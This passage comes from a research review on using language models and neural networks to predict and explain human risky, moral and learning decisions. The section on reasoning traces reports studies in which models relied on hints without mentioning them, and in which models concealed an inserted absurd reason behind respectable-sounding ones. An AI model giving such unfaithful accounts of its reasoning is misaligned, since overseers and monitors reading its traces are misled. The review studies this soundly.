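| Qwen without reasoning, Centaur's method | 0.0155 | 12 points |
| Prospect theory with neural components | 0.0204 | 14 points |
| Mixture of Theories, a neural network | 0.0113 | 11 points |

The three trained versions of Qwen did not differ significantly in accuracy, so writing out reasons had no detectable effect. This result depended on starting with a capable model. When the researchers repeated the experiment with the smaller Gemma-2-2B, the version that wrote out reasons had a typical error of 23 points, compared with 13 for the versions that did not.

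### Were the reasons any good?

The most common ideas in the trained model's traces were expected value (a gamble's average payout) and risk aversion. Zhu and colleagues take this as a sign that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. But the model was prompted to forecast other people's choices. A good forecaster would calculate expected values because they help predict what people choose, even if those people never calculated anything.

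To judge the quality of the reasoning, the researchers showed 20 volunteers, mostly graduate students and academics, pairs of reasoning traces, one from before training and one from after, with the predictions removed. The volunteers found the later trace more reasonable 61.5% of the time. This measures how convincing the reasoning is, not whether it is true.

The researchers also swapped traces between the two versions. The untrained model's typical error fell from 26 points to 15 when it was given the trained model's trace, and the trained model did as badly as the untrained one when the swap went the other way. The text of the trace therefore affects the prediction. But the researchers removed only the final percentages before swapping, so a trace could still contain the conclusion that most people would prefer B, which could pass on the answer even if the reasons in the trace were irrelevant.

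A more informative test used artificial choices that followed a known rule. In one set, choices depended only on complexity, meaning how many possible outcomes each option had. If A had one outcome and B had two, two-thirds of the artificial people chose A, whatever the payouts. The model learned to predict these choices almost perfectly. During training, complexity rose from about the 16th to about the 6th most common reason in the model's traces, but several reasons that had nothing to do with the choices were still more common. Zhu and colleagues suggest that this happened because the prompt still described the task as predicting human choices.

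### Three stories for one choice

The same problem can arise with a single gamble. Suppose people can accept or refuse a bet with an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10. The bet is worth $1 on average, but most people refuse it, and a model predicts this correctly. At least three reasons could explain why they refuse.

People may be averse to risk in general. For example, they might value a bet at its average payout minus a fifth of the gap between its best and worst outcomes, which makes this bet worth 1 − 22/5 = −$3.40. They may be averse to losses in particular. If losses count double, the bet is worth 0.5 × 12 − 0.5 × 20 = −$4. Or they may use a simple heuristic and pick whichever option has the better worst outcome.

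A model could write any of these before its prediction and earn the same reward. Other choices would separate them.

| Options | Risk aversion | Loss aversion | Better worst outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing, or an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| $20, or an even chance of $32 or $10 | Take the $20 | Gamble | Take the $20 |
| $20, or an even chance of $60 or $19 | Gamble | Gamble | Take the $20 |

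The second row adds $20 to every outcome of the first, so nobody can lose money. But if people treat the sure $20 as already theirs, getting $10 still feels like a loss, and loss aversion predicts that they take the $20. Loss aversion therefore doesn't make a definite prediction until someone states what people count as a loss.

### What would make it an explanation?

Wang (2026), in *LLMs Should Not Yet Be Credited with Decision Explanation*, separates three easily confused claims. A model predicts decisions if it captures patterns in what people choose, and accuracy on new choices is enough to show this. It generates rationales if it produces coherent, plausible accounts of choices, which readers or experts can judge. It explains decisions only if its accounts track what produced or shaped those decisions. Wang credits work like Zhu and colleagues' with prediction, rationales and perhaps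 useful hypotheses, but not yet with explanation.

For that, Wang sets a standard with four parts:

- Researchers must say what the account is about. Sensitivity to losses, a general dislike of risk and attention to large prizes are different targets.
- They must show that weaker systems would fail the same test. One such system predicts a choice and then attaches a plausible reason to it, and another repeats textbook terms.
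- The evidence must suit the target. Changing what counts as a loss tests loss aversion, while eye movements are better evidence about attention.
- The claim must stay within the tasks, people and level of analysis that the researchers tested.

Wang lists artificial choices with a known rule among the useful tests. Zhu and colleagues had already tried this, with mixed results. The model predicted the choices very well but often gave irrelevant reasons. This is a good argument against treating accurate prediction plus a plausible reason as explanation enough, as some researchers would. A fairer complaint is that many explicit models of choice also rest on little more than fit, so they would have to meet the same standard.

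Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, apply a similar test to explanations of language models' behaviour. Google's Gemma-3-27B misstated the range of a random-number function in 26 of 30 answers. One proposed explanation was that the function's parameter names, "max" and "min", had misled it, which predicts that renaming them should help. When the researchers renamed them "a" and "b", the error appeared in only 1 of 30 answers. The test is easy to run on a model because it can answer slightly different versions of a question many times without remembering the earlier ones. Psychologists usually need more participants because people remember the earlier versions.

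### Does the trace show how the model reached its answer?

A language model's reasoning trace can accurately describe the model's reasoning, people's reasoning, or neither. Suppose a model predicts people's choices by comparing average payouts and describes this method in its trace, but the people just avoid the worst outcome. The trace is then a false explanation of their choices, even though it accurately describes how the model made its prediction.

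A language model's explanation may not even describe how the model itself reached its answer. In a common test, researchers put a hint in the question and check whether it changes the answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) cites a study in which models trained to reason mentioned the hint in less than 20% of the cases where they had relied on it.

Traces seem more faithful when the problem is hard. In *Reasoning Theater*, Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict the final answers of two large models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B, from their activations partway through a trace. On fairly easy questions that mainly required recall, the probes could often identify the answer long before the text showed any sign of it. On graduate-level science questions, the probes' accuracy rose more gradually as the reasoning went on, and for DeepSeek-R1 it rose at almost the same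 rate as the accuracy of a monitor that read only the text.

Rewarding a model for correct answers doesn't reliably make it depend on its reasoning trace. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, trained a smaller Qwen2.5 model this way on 40 kinds of puzzle. They then cut its traces short at different points and measured how much the probability of its final answer changed. On 19 of the 40, the model depended on its trace less after training than before. Effective remedies included training the model first on a few good examples of reasoning and adding a reward for depending on the trace.

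The swaps by Zhu and colleagues suggest that their model depended on its traces, but swapping text may exaggerate how much. Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026), in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?*, gave Qwen3-4B puzzles in which it had to follow a chain of made-up facts. When they edited one step in the text of the trace, the model switched to the answer implied by the new step 88% of the time. When they left the text alone and replaced only the model's activations at that step, it switched 77% of the time. The second figure is still high, but these were simple puzzles with one correct chain of steps, and predicting what a crowd will choose is much less orderly.

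Explanations that a model gives afterwards seem even less reliable. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked three models for lists such as the five greatest scientists of the 20th century. They inserted into the reasoning trace a reason to leave out an obvious candidate, such as Einstein, who had appeared in more than 99% of the lists before the insertion. The models usually left the candidate out. When asked why, they seldom gave the inserted reason if it was absurd, such as hatred of humans, and instead gave respectable reasons, such as wanting a range of scientific fields. When the inserted reason was milder, they disclosed it 14% to 71% of the time, depending on the model.

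### Do people know their own reasons?

People do something similar in experiments on choice blindness. In the original study, participants looked at pairs of photographs and chose the face they found more attractive. The researchers sometimes used a card trick to hand them the other photograph, then asked why they had chosen it. Participants immediately noticed only 13% of the swaps, and many gave reasons for a choice they had not made. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson argued in 1977 that people are largely unaware of what drives their choices and work out their reasons afterwards. If they are right, it may seem unfair to expect more of a language model.

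More recent evidence suggests that people who give a false reason for a choice can still know what they chose. Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring sight in choice blindness*, ran a computer version of the experiment with 41 participants, who pointed out 56% of the swaps at the time. Afterwards, they correctly identified most of the rest. Their pupils had also widened when they saw the wrong picture, even on trials where they said nothing. Some thought they had pressed the wrong key or that the swaps were part of the experiment. Of the ten who never mentioned a swap, eight said they had given reasons for the picture in front of them.

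*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) measured how much people know about the way they choose. Each participant made 100 choices between homes or films that differed in nine features, then reported how much each feature had mattered. The researchers compared these reports with the weights in explicit models fitted to the participant's choices. The average correlation was 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and 0.57 for films. Between 35% and 47% of participants also correctly identified the method they had used to combine the features, compared with the 17% expected from guessing.

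Other people saw all of a participant's choices and earned money for working out the weights. Their average correlations were lower, about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. Participants therefore seemed to know something about their decisions that these observers did not work out from the choices.

A language model that explains human choices is like these observers. It can learn from people's choices and from what others have written about choosing, but it didn't make the decisions. It may know more about its own decisions. In *Self-Interpretability*, Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o to choose on behalf of 100 imaginary characters with random preferences, then asked it how heavily it weighed each feature. The correlation between its reports and its choices was 0.54, and further training on accurate reports raised it to 0.74. This is encouraging for anyone who wants to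 understand the model, but the study didn't test whether the model can explain the choices of real people.

Wang thinks the comparison with people supports caution. Psychologists check people's stated reasons against other evidence rather than assuming they are correct. Morris and colleagues could do this only because they had explicit models to compare the reports with.

### From a stated reason to a formal model

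A stated reason can be useful even if it is wrong, as long as researchers turn it into something they can test. "People hate losing money" predicts very little, but a formal model might express the same idea as a number, w, by which a person multiplies losses. That person should then accept an even chance of winning $12 or losing $10 only if w is below 1.2. If their other choices suggest that w is 2, they should refuse to risk $10 on an even bet unless the prize is more than $20. If they take the bet for a $13 prize, the model is wrong about them, even if the stated reason sounded plausible.

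Researchers have begun to use language models to propose explanations of human decisions. Binz and colleagues, for example, turned a strategy that DeepSeek-R1 had described in words into a formal model. In *NeuroCogMap Reveals Cognitive Organization of Large Language Models*, one AI agent proposes a mechanism that an existing model of the two-step task may lack, and another writes it as code.

The proposals are likely to be familiar. Zhu and colleagues think reinforcement learning mostly brings out ideas a model already contains, and they doubt it would have led a model to prospect theory before anyone had thought of the theory. It could still help researchers find which known idea best fits which choices, or apply an idea from another field, such as physics, to human behaviour.

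Language models can also analyse what people say while they are deciding. *Rethinking Think-Aloud in the Age of Language Models* describes 44,038 recordings of people thinking aloud about risky choices, each paired with the choice they made. Language models given the transcripts predicted the choices better than classic cognitive models and neural networks did. Part of this advantage may be trivial, because people sometimes announce their choice before they make it.

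That would not explain the results of *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior* (Xie, Jagadish and colleagues, 2026) if the finished models had to predict new choices from the gambles alone. The researchers gave language models such transcripts as well as the choices and had them search for formal models of risky choice. The resulting models predicted held-out data significantly better than models based only on choices, and also had different structures. The transcripts had led the search to different hypotheses about how people choose, which researchers could then test without relying on people's explanations of their own choices.

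## Can an opaque model show where an explicit model is wrong?

Any formal model of how people decide will mispredict some choices. Some of these errors occur because the model is wrong or incomplete, and others only because people are inconsistent.

*Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) introduced a method that counts an error against an explicit model only if a better model could have avoided it. The method, scientific regret minimization, takes its name from machine learning. Researchers train an accurate opaque model, usually a neural network, on the same choices as the explicit model. They list the cases where the two models' predictions differ most, look for what those cases have in common, and add a feature with a psychological meaning to the explicit model. They then refit the explicit model and repeat the process until it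 predicts about as well as the network.

### Separating mistakes from noise

The usual way to improve a model is to study its largest residuals, the differences between what it predicted and what people did. Suppose 30% of people in general would accept a certain gamble. A researcher who asks ten people won't always find exactly three who accept, so the observed share differs from the true rate by chance. On average,

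expected squared error = (true rate − model's prediction)² + noise variance

For a share based on n people, the variance from sampling noise is true rate × (1 − true rate) / n. With a true rate of 30% and 10 people, that is 0.3 × 0.7 / 10 = 0.021. If a model predicts 40%, its squared gap from the true rate is 0.01, so its expected squared error is 0.01 + 0.021 = 0.031, about two-thirds of which is sampling noise.

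Noise is most misleading when researchers pick out a model's largest errors. Suppose ten people consider each gamble and the true acceptance rate is 30%. Six or more of them will accept about 4.7% of the time, and none will accept about 2.8% of the time. In a study of 1,000 such gambles, a model that correctly predicts 30% would appear wrong by at least 30 percentage points on about 75 of them.

A network can help because it learns from thousands of similar gambles and doesn't depend on the ten people who saw this one. The table shows two invented gambles.

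| | Gamble 1 | Gamble 2 |
|---|---|---|
| True rate | 30% | 50% |
| Explicit model's prediction | 30% | 30% |
| Observed share | 60% | 50% |
| Network's prediction | 33% | 47% |
| Gap between explicit model and observed share | 30 points | 20 points |
| Gap between explicit model and network | 3 points | 17 points |

A researcher who looks at ordinary residuals will start with gamble 1, even though the explicit model is exactly right there. By comparing the explicit model with the network, the researcher can find the explicit model's error on gamble 2.

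The network is a better guide than the observed shares as long as its squared error is smaller than the noise variance. For gamble 2, the squared error is 0.0009 and the noise variance is 0.025. Agrawal and colleagues confirmed this in a simulation where they fitted a straight line to noisy points from a curve. Once the network's error fell below the noise, comparing the line with the network was a better way to find where the line was wrong than comparing it with the noisy points.

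Researchers can't check this condition directly with real people because nobody knows the true rate. Agrawal and colleagues instead trusted the network once it outperformed the explicit model on held-out data. This is reasonable because noise adds the same amount to both models' expected squared errors, so the model with the lower error is closer to the true rates on average, though it can still be further away in particular cases.

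### Fifteen million moral decisions

Agrawal and colleagues tried the method on data from the Moral Machine, an online experiment in which people from over 200 countries decided whom a self-driving car should kill in an unavoidable crash. They used the 15.2 million decisions in which an empty car had to hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The groups were drawn from 20 kinds of character, such as girls, doctors, criminals and dogs.

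The explicit model gave each kind of character a value and added up the values on each side. It subtracted a penalty if the car had to swerve to save that side, and another if the pedestrians were crossing illegally. With these 22 weights, it predicted 75.6% of held-out decisions correctly, while a network with more than 3,000 weights predicted 76.8%. The network also had a better AIC, because the penalty for its extra weights is trivial with so much data.

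The explicit model's largest ordinary residual came from a dilemma in which a car was heading for a man, a woman, a girl and a male executive, and could swerve into a dog and three cats. In the data, 99.4% of 649 participants chose to kill the people, while the explicit model had predicted 11.5% and the network 16.8%. Agrawal and colleagues treated this result as noise because between 11.3% and 25.5% of participants chose to kill the people in 44 similar dilemmas. Chance could hardly turn a rate of about 17% into 99.4% among 649 people, so a fault in the recorded data seems more likely. In either case, changing the explicit model to fit this result would have been a mistake.

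Comparing the explicit model with the network led the researchers to dilemmas in which a person was crossing illegally in front of the car and an animal was crossing legally on the other side. In one of these, 30% of 2,541 participants chose to kill the person. The network predicted 27%, but the explicit model predicted 70%, because its penalties for swerving and for crossing illegally together outweighed the difference in value between a person and an animal. The researchers added a rule that favours people over animals regardless of who is crossing legally.

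They found a similar problem with old and young pedestrians. The experiment's designers had deliberately varied six contrasts, including these two, so the researchers added all six. In later rounds they added finer contrasts, such as between pregnant women and other people, and combinations of these with the crossing signal and the car's direction.

| Model | Held-out decisions predicted correctly |
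|---|---|
| Original explicit model | 75.6% |
| With six contrasts | 76.0% |
| With finer contrasts | 76.4% |
| With two-way combinations | 76.4% |
| With three-way combinations | 76.8% |
| Network | 76.8% |

An automatic search did less well. A statistical procedure started with 1,562 features, including every combination of two or three of the original ones, and discarded those that didn't help. The remaining 181 features gave an accuracy of 75.8%. Combinations of three could not express a contrast such as people against animals, which depends on all 20 kinds of character at once.

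The final model by Agrawal and colleagues has about 210 weights. Each has a label, and they call the model entirely interpretable, but some weights no longer mean what their labels suggest. The weights for a dog and a man are nearly equal, at 0.333 and 0.339, because separate features now represent the preference for people. To work out the model's overall preference for the man over the dog, a reader has to add up several weights and know who is crossing legally.

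### Finding the faulty assumption

A list of the cases a theory mispredicts doesn't show which of its assumptions caused the errors. In *Using large-scale experiments and machine learning to discover theories of human decision-making*, Peterson, Bourgin and colleagues (2021) tested the assumptions. They collected choices between 9,831 pairs of gambles, over 30 times as many pairs as the largest earlier collection, and ordered theories of choice from those that assume the most to those that assume the least.

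Expected value, at the bottom, is the sum of the payouts, each multiplied by its probability. Expected utility theory replaces each payout with what it is worth to the person, so a second $100 can be worth less than the first. Prospect theory also replaces each probability with the weight the person gives it, since people may treat a 1% chance as if it were larger. Higher up, a gamble's value can depend on its payouts and probabilities in any way. At the top, the choice can depend in any way on both gambles together.

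Theorists normally choose a formula for the utility curve, so a theory may fail only because the formula was wrong. Peterson and colleagues had neural networks learn the best curve or function that each theory allowed. A poor result was therefore evidence against the theory's assumptions, not just against one version of it. They measured how often each model predicted the option that most people chose.

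| Theory, in its best learned form | Majority choices predicted |
|---|---|
| Expected utility | 81.4% |
| Prospect theory | 82.3% |
| Any function of both gambles | 84.8% |

Prediction error fell most at the last step, when the researchers dropped the assumption that people value each gamble on its own. Under that assumption, $20 for certain is worth the same whether the alternative is a chance of winning $40 or a risk of losing $100.

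Testing more networks narrowed the problem down. Letting a payout's value depend on the other payouts in the same gamble improved predictions only slightly, but letting it also depend on the payouts in the other gamble improved them markedly. Letting the probabilities affect one another added little.

Peterson and colleagues then looked for the kinds of problem where the unrestricted network most outperformed classic theory. In some, every outcome of one gamble was better than every outcome of the other. In others, people had to weigh likely losses against high uncertainty. The researchers concluded that people may use different strategies for different problems, and built a model called a mixture of theories, which blends two utility curves, only one of which gives losses extra weight, and two ways of treating probabilities, only one of which exaggerates small ones. When every outcome of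 one gamble is better, the model instead uses a fixed probability that people will choose the worse gamble.

The new model predicted 84.2% of majority choices and had a slightly lower prediction error than the unrestricted network. But small neural networks set how much of each curve the model uses for each problem, so part of the model is still opaque. The researchers could identify only which features of a problem best predicted the blend, such as the largest and smallest payouts.

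### When there is too little data

Theories written by people outperformed Peterson and colleagues' networks when the data included only as many problems as earlier experiments had used. This limits scientific regret minimization, because a network that predicts worse than a theory is a poor guide to the theory's mistakes.

One solution is to give the learning algorithm a theory to start from. *Predicting human decisions with behavioral theories and machine learning* (Plonsky, Apel and colleagues, 2019) describes a 2018 competition to predict choices in 60 new gambling problems after training on 210 others. The winning entry combined many small decision trees. Its inputs included the predictions of BEAST, a theory in which people combine a gamble's expected value with the results of several kinds of mental simulation. They also included 13 features based on the mechanisms that BEAST proposes.

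The organisers converted each entry's error into the number of people a researcher would have to observe before those people's average choice predicted the next person's choice better than the entry did. The winner scored 23.7. The best entry without machine learning, which relied heavily on BEAST, scored 22.7, and the difference was not significant. The only entry that used no behavioural theory scored 15.2.

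In the final version of the paper, Plonsky, Apel and colleagues (2025) report that the winning model also predicted two large data sets better than neural networks trained on extensive data and dozens of behavioural models. A theory can therefore improve predictions even when data are plentiful. The combined model also helped them refine BEAST. Its predictions in the competition correlated at 0.963 with BEAST's, so the few problems on which the two disagreed were an obvious place to look for BEAST's mistakes.

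The best theory to start from may depend on the data. BEAST did best in the competitions, but *Beyond analytic bounds* describes a comparison of 58 published models on another large data set, where a version of prospect theory predicted individuals' choices best.

### Choosing between two products

Another solution is to use a network already trained on other experiments. Binz and colleagues did this with Centaur to study a task with fewer than 100 participants, using only data from participants they had left out of Centaur's training.

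Each participant made 96 choices between two fictitious products. Four experts had either approved or not approved each product, and participants knew how reliable each expert was. An expert with a reliability of 90% picks the better product 90% of the time when approving only one of the two. This was one of the choices:

| | Expert 1 (90%) | Expert 2 (80%) | Expert 3 (70%) | Expert 4 (60%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
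| Product A | Yes | No | No | Yes |
| Product B | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The original study considered three strategies. Counting approvals favors B, by three to two. Weighting each approval by the expert's reliability also favors B, by 2.1 to 1.5. The third, take-the-best, follows the most reliable expert who approves one product but not the other, so it favors A.

Binz and colleagues asked DeepSeek-R1 to explain records of such choices. It suggested that a participant chose the product with more approvals and, if the products were tied, followed the most reliable expert. As a formal model, this strategy fitted better than any of the original three models, with an AIC of 181.7. But Centaur fitted better still, with an AIC of 72.5, so the choices were much more predictable than the strategy could account for.

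The researchers then inspected the ten choices on which Centaur's advantage was greatest. In all ten, the participant picked the product with fewer approvals overall but the approval of a more reliable expert. In the example above, the participant chose A, whereas the two-step strategy predicts B because it uses reliability only to break ties.

Binz and colleagues therefore replaced the strict rule with a weighted average of counting and take-the-best:

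expert weights = s × (1, 0.5, 0.25, 0.125) + (1 − s) × (1, 1, 1, 1)

The first set of weights reproduces take-the-best, because 1 is more than the sum of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. The second set counts approvals. The researchers fitted the parameter s, which lies between 0 and 1, separately for each participant. If s is 0.9, the experts' weights are about 1, 0.55, 0.33 and 0.21, so A scores 1.21 and B scores 1.09. If s is below 0.8, B scores higher. The new model's AIC was 71.7, slightly better than Centaur's.

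Binz and colleagues' formula is a weighted sum, although they conclude that people combine heuristics and don't use one. Its weights fall more steeply than the experts' reliabilities. Someone who never counted approvals or used take-the-best, but trusted the first expert nearly twice as much as the second, would make the same choices. Such weights could be sensible, because if the experts make mistakes independently, the best weights are proportional to the logarithm of each expert's odds of being right, which gives 1, 0.63, 0.39 and 0.18. The model fits well because it has roughly the right weights, but the fit doesn't show how people arrive at them.

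Binz, Rmus and colleagues (2025) found similar evidence in a follow-up study, *Automated scientific minimization of regret*, in which a language model made the revisions. One of the rules it wrote gave adjustable extra weight to the most reliable expert and had an AIC of 71.73.

### What the comparison can miss

An opaque model may predict people better for reasons unrelated to the theory. Centaur relies heavily on the order of a person's earlier choices, so if a participant tended to alternate between the two keys, Centaur could use that habit to predict the next choice. The choices it predicted this way would appear among the explicit model's mistakes, although no rule about expert ratings could account for them. The ten choices that the researchers inspected shared a pattern in the ratings, which makes this explanation less likely. Showing Centaur each pair of products on its own, as Binz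 and colleagues did with gambles, would test directly whether it still predicted the choices that the explicit model missed.

Somebody also has to recognise the pattern. Binz, Rmus and colleagues call the usual procedure the "method of staring". It worked for four ratings per product but is harder with richer material. *Algorithmic Behavioral Science* reports that the pixels in defendants' mugshots explain nearly half of the predictable variation in judges' decisions about whom to jail before trial. Much of that remains after accounting for race, skin colour and other known factors. The algorithm shows that something in the photographs matters, but a person still has to work out what. Agrawal and colleagues see an advantage in keeping a person involved, because a network can exploit irrelevant clues that a researcher would not put into a theory, such as which hospital a medical image came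 from.

The repaired model may also fit chance patterns in the data. In the product study, the researchers used the same participants, probably no more than ten, to find the pattern, fit the new model and score it. AIC penalises the extra parameter but doesn't correct for the search that led to it.

The best way to check an effect found in existing data is to run a new experiment. Agrawal and colleagues recruited 2,086 people to test three effects that they had found in the Moral Machine data. One was that people favor criminals over animals less strongly than they favor other humans over animals. When the car was heading for a man who was crossing legally, 65% of participants chose to save him over a dog if he was a criminal, compared with 87% to 89% if he was homeless, old or an ordinary adult.

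Another prediction concerned children who cross illegally. In the Moral Machine data, participants were less likely to save these children if an adult was with them. The new experiment found a significant difference in three of the four cases where the researchers expected one. But in the tables of the 2019 version, the difference is in the opposite direction, so either the column labels are wrong or the effect did not replicate.

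Mistakes that both models make are the hardest to find. If the true rate is 50% and both models predict 30%, the gap between them is zero, so the case never appears on the list. The models are especially likely to share a mistake if they lack the same information. In the Moral Machine study, neither model's input included anything about the person who was deciding. Suppose half of the participants always save the younger pedestrian and the other half choose at random. Both models could correctly predict that 75% of decisions will favour the younger pedestrian, and the researchers would not investigate further, although no individual participant favours the younger pedestrian 75% of the time.

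To find differences like these, researchers need a reference model whose input includes either the identity of the person making each choice or, as with Centaur, that person's earlier choices.

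## Can interpretable structure and neural flexibility be built into one model?

Peterson and colleagues' mixture of theories was a hybrid model, one that joins explicit, interpretable structure to learned neural components. Hybrid models keep some of the neural network's flexibility in the finished theory, whereas scientific regret minimization leaves the network out.

Researchers combine interpretable structure and neural flexibility in two main ways. Some restrict a neural network enough that people can interpret what it does. Others write out as many steps of a task as they can and use a language model for the rest.

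### Networks with one or two units

Any model that learns from playing slot machines must carry information from one play to the next. The Rescorla-Wagner learner carries one value for each machine. A recurrent neural network carries the activity of its internal units, and training determines what those units store. *Discovering cognitive strategies with tiny recurrent neural networks* (Ji-An, Benna and Mattar, 2025) tested networks with as few as one unit on eight datasets from six learning tasks.

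In the three animal tasks, monkeys, rats or mice chose between two actions whose chances of reward changed without warning. In two of them, each action usually led to one place but sometimes to another, like the spaceships in the two-step task. The researchers fitted networks to each animal separately and compared them with more than 30 classical models on held-out choices. The networks predicted the choices best on every data set. Two units were enough for most tasks and four for the most complicated one, and larger networks did no better.

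A network with one or two units still has 40 to 80 weights, compared with 2 to 10 parameters in the classical models. But the weights stay fixed after training, and only the units change from play to play. With one unit and two actions, the network carries forward only a single number, how strongly it favours one action over the other. Ji-An and colleagues could therefore draw the network's whole procedure as a graph of how much the current preference changes after each of the four possible events (either action, rewarded or not).

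They drew the same graph for classical models. In a learner like Rescorla-Wagner, a reward from the less favoured action causes a large change because it is unexpected, while in a Bayesian learner already confident about which action is better, the same reward causes only a small change. The one-unit network fitted to one of the monkeys looked more like Rescorla-Wagner, but its lines curved in a way that none of the classical models' lines did. In effect, the monkey's learning rate depended on how strong its preference already was.

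The two-unit network behaved more oddly, moving the value of an unrewarded action towards the value of the other action. A failure therefore made the monkey less sure which action was better. Suppose the monkey values the action it has just tried at 0.2 and the other action at 0.6, and gets no reward. With a learning rate of 0.2, the Rescorla-Wagner rule would lower the first value to 0.16, while the network's update at the same rate would raise it to 0.28.

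Ji-An and colleagues wrote this rule into a classical model. The revised model predicted the monkey's choices better than models in which values fade towards zero, and almost as well as the two-unit network. This is good evidence that they had interpreted the network correctly, because a wrong interpretation would probably not have improved another model.

They also found that when an action led to a reward by its less common route, several rats and mice became roughly indifferent between the two actions. None of the classical models predicted this. Animals that showed the effect more strongly tended to do better at the task, with a correlation of 0.62.

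People were harder to model this way because each participant in the three human data sets made only 150 to 200 choices, while the tiny networks needed 500 to 3,000 to overtake the classical models. The researchers therefore trained a large "teacher" network on all the participants, then trained a small network for each person to match the teacher's probabilities. These small networks also beat the classical models, but the best had between 5 and 20 units. That is too many dimensions to graph, so the researchers summarised the networks with linear regressions, which are only approximations. And because the teacher learned from all the participants, one person's network may also reflect other people's habits.

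### Charging a network for information

Ji-An and colleagues chose the number of units by trying several. Miller, Eckstein and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Model Discovery via Disentangled RNNs*, instead made the network pay for each variable it used. Their network has five internal variables, each with a small network of its own to update it. Information reaches these variables, and passes from one play to the next, through bottlenecks that add noise:

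output = multiplier × input + random noise

Training sets the multiplier and the amount of noise. When the multiplier is 0 and the noise is at a standard level, nothing gets through and the bottleneck costs nothing. When the multiplier is near 1 and there is little noise, most of the information gets through, at a cost. Training then minimises

prediction error + β × total cost of the bottlenecks

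A variable therefore stays in use only if it improves the predictions by more than the penalty for using it. Researchers choose β, and a higher β gives a simpler model.

Miller and colleagues first tried the method on choices made by two simulated learners they had written. One learner kept a separate value for each of two actions. The network used two of its five variables, and each changed only after one of the actions, as the learner's values did. The network also recovered the structure of the other learner, which kept an average of all recent rewards and used it to update a preference between the actions.

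They then tested the networks on choices by 20 rats between two actions whose chances of reward drifted over time. Researchers had already worked extensively on a model of these data, which has a part that favors recently rewarded actions, a slower part that favors repeating earlier choices and a very slow part that resembles the gambler's fallacy. The networks predicted the rats' choices about as well as this model when β was 0.003, and slightly better when it was 0.001. With β at 0.001, they also did about as well as a standard recurrent network with no bottlenecks.

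For one rat, Miller and colleagues show that the network uses more variables as β falls. At 0.03 it used one variable, which combined reward-seeking with repetition. At 0.01 it added a slower variable for repetition alone. At 0.003 it added a third, very slow variable that changed how the other two were updated. The slow part of the hand-built model has no such effect, because it acts only on the choice. The network therefore predicts, unlike the hand-built model, that silencing the slow signal in the rat's brain would change how the rat learns afterwards.

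The three networks can't all describe the rat's mechanism correctly, and fit alone isn't enough to choose β. Miller and colleagues acknowledge that a network isn't guaranteed to match the animal's real mechanism, and suggest treating the method as a way to generate hypotheses.

Brain recordings can narrow the choice. Jain (2025) fitted a single disentangled network to mice's choices and dopamine recordings, so the same internal variables had to account for both. *Disentangling Interpretable Cognitive Variables That Support Human Generalization* extends the method to 41 people who did a more complicated task in a brain scanner. The researchers found variables that matched the task's hidden structure. But they had first trained the network on simulated data from a hand-built model, so some of the match may come from that model rather than the participants.

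### Replacing the parts of a learning model

Researchers can also start with an explicit model and replace its parts with networks. This is a form of substitution in which the new part learns from the data instead of always being right. Eckstein, Summerfield and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid neural–cognitive models reveal how memory shapes human reward learning*, did this with 617,871 choices by 862 people. Participants chose among four options that each gave between 1 and 100 points, and these rewards drifted over time.

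The best explicit model the researchers found had six parameters. It updated the chosen option's value by the Rescorla-Wagner rule, let the other values fade back to a starting point, and added a tendency to repeat or avoid the last choice. The researchers then replaced its update rule with a series of networks, each given more information than the last, and changed the part that handles repetition in a similar way. The table shows how well each model predicted the choices of new participants. Guessing would score 25%.

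| Model | What determines the chosen option's new value | Choices predicted |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit model | A fixed formula, from the old value and the reward | 60.6% |
| Hybrid 1 | A network, from the old value and the reward | 60.8% |
| Hybrid 2 | A network, from the reward and the values of all four options | 65.4% |
| Hybrid 3 | A network, from the reward and a separate memory of past rewards | 68.3% |
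| Unrestricted recurrent network | No separate values | 68.3% |

The network in hybrid 1 could have learned any formula, but it learned one very close to Rescorla-Wagner and predicted no better. The explicit model's predictions were therefore not limited by its formula. On this task, any model that updates a value from only the old value and the latest reward is unlikely to do much better, whatever formula it uses. Fitting the network replaced a one-by-one search through such formulas, which could have taken researchers years.

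Eckstein and colleagues then examined the network in hybrid 3. After each play, it converted the reward directly into a value along an S-shaped curve, without calculating a prediction error. Its memory adjusted the curve, which became steeper after a run of large rewards, so the difference between 60 and 70 points had more effect on the next choice. Some parts of the memory tracked only the last few rewards, while others tracked the whole session.

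The hybrids were also tested by having them make choices on their own, the kind of test on which Centaur did badly. With a starting value of 50 and a learning rate of 0.5, the Rescorla-Wagner value of an option that pays 40 points and then 60 goes from 50 to 45 to 52.5. If the option pays 80 and then 60, the value goes from 50 to 65 to 62.5. The explicit model is therefore more likely to stay with the option whose payouts are falling. People were more likely to stay with the one whose payouts were rising, as though they expected the rise to continue. Hybrids 2 and 3 reproduced this preference, but hybrid 1 did not. People also chose the same option 6.9 times in a row on average, compared with 4.5 times for hybrid 1 and 7.5 times for hybrid 3.

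### What a flexible part can absorb

When a model has explicit and neural parts, the neural part can make up for mistakes in the explicit part. Suppose a person has a learning rate of 0.4, but the explicit part of a hybrid uses 0.2. After a reward of 1, the value the person assigns to a machine rises from 0.5 to 0.7, but the explicit part predicts 0.6. If the neural part can add whatever is missing, it will learn to add 0.1. The hybrid then fits perfectly, but a researcher who reads the learning rate from the explicit part will get 0.2 instead of 0.4.

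Limiting the information each network receives makes this less likely. In hybrid 3, the network that handles rewards doesn't receive information about which option the person chose, and the network that handles repetition doesn't receive information about the rewards. When Eckstein and colleagues removed such limits, none of the changes improved the predictions. That supports the way they divided the model, but people may not have a given limit even if it doesn't worsen the model's predictions.

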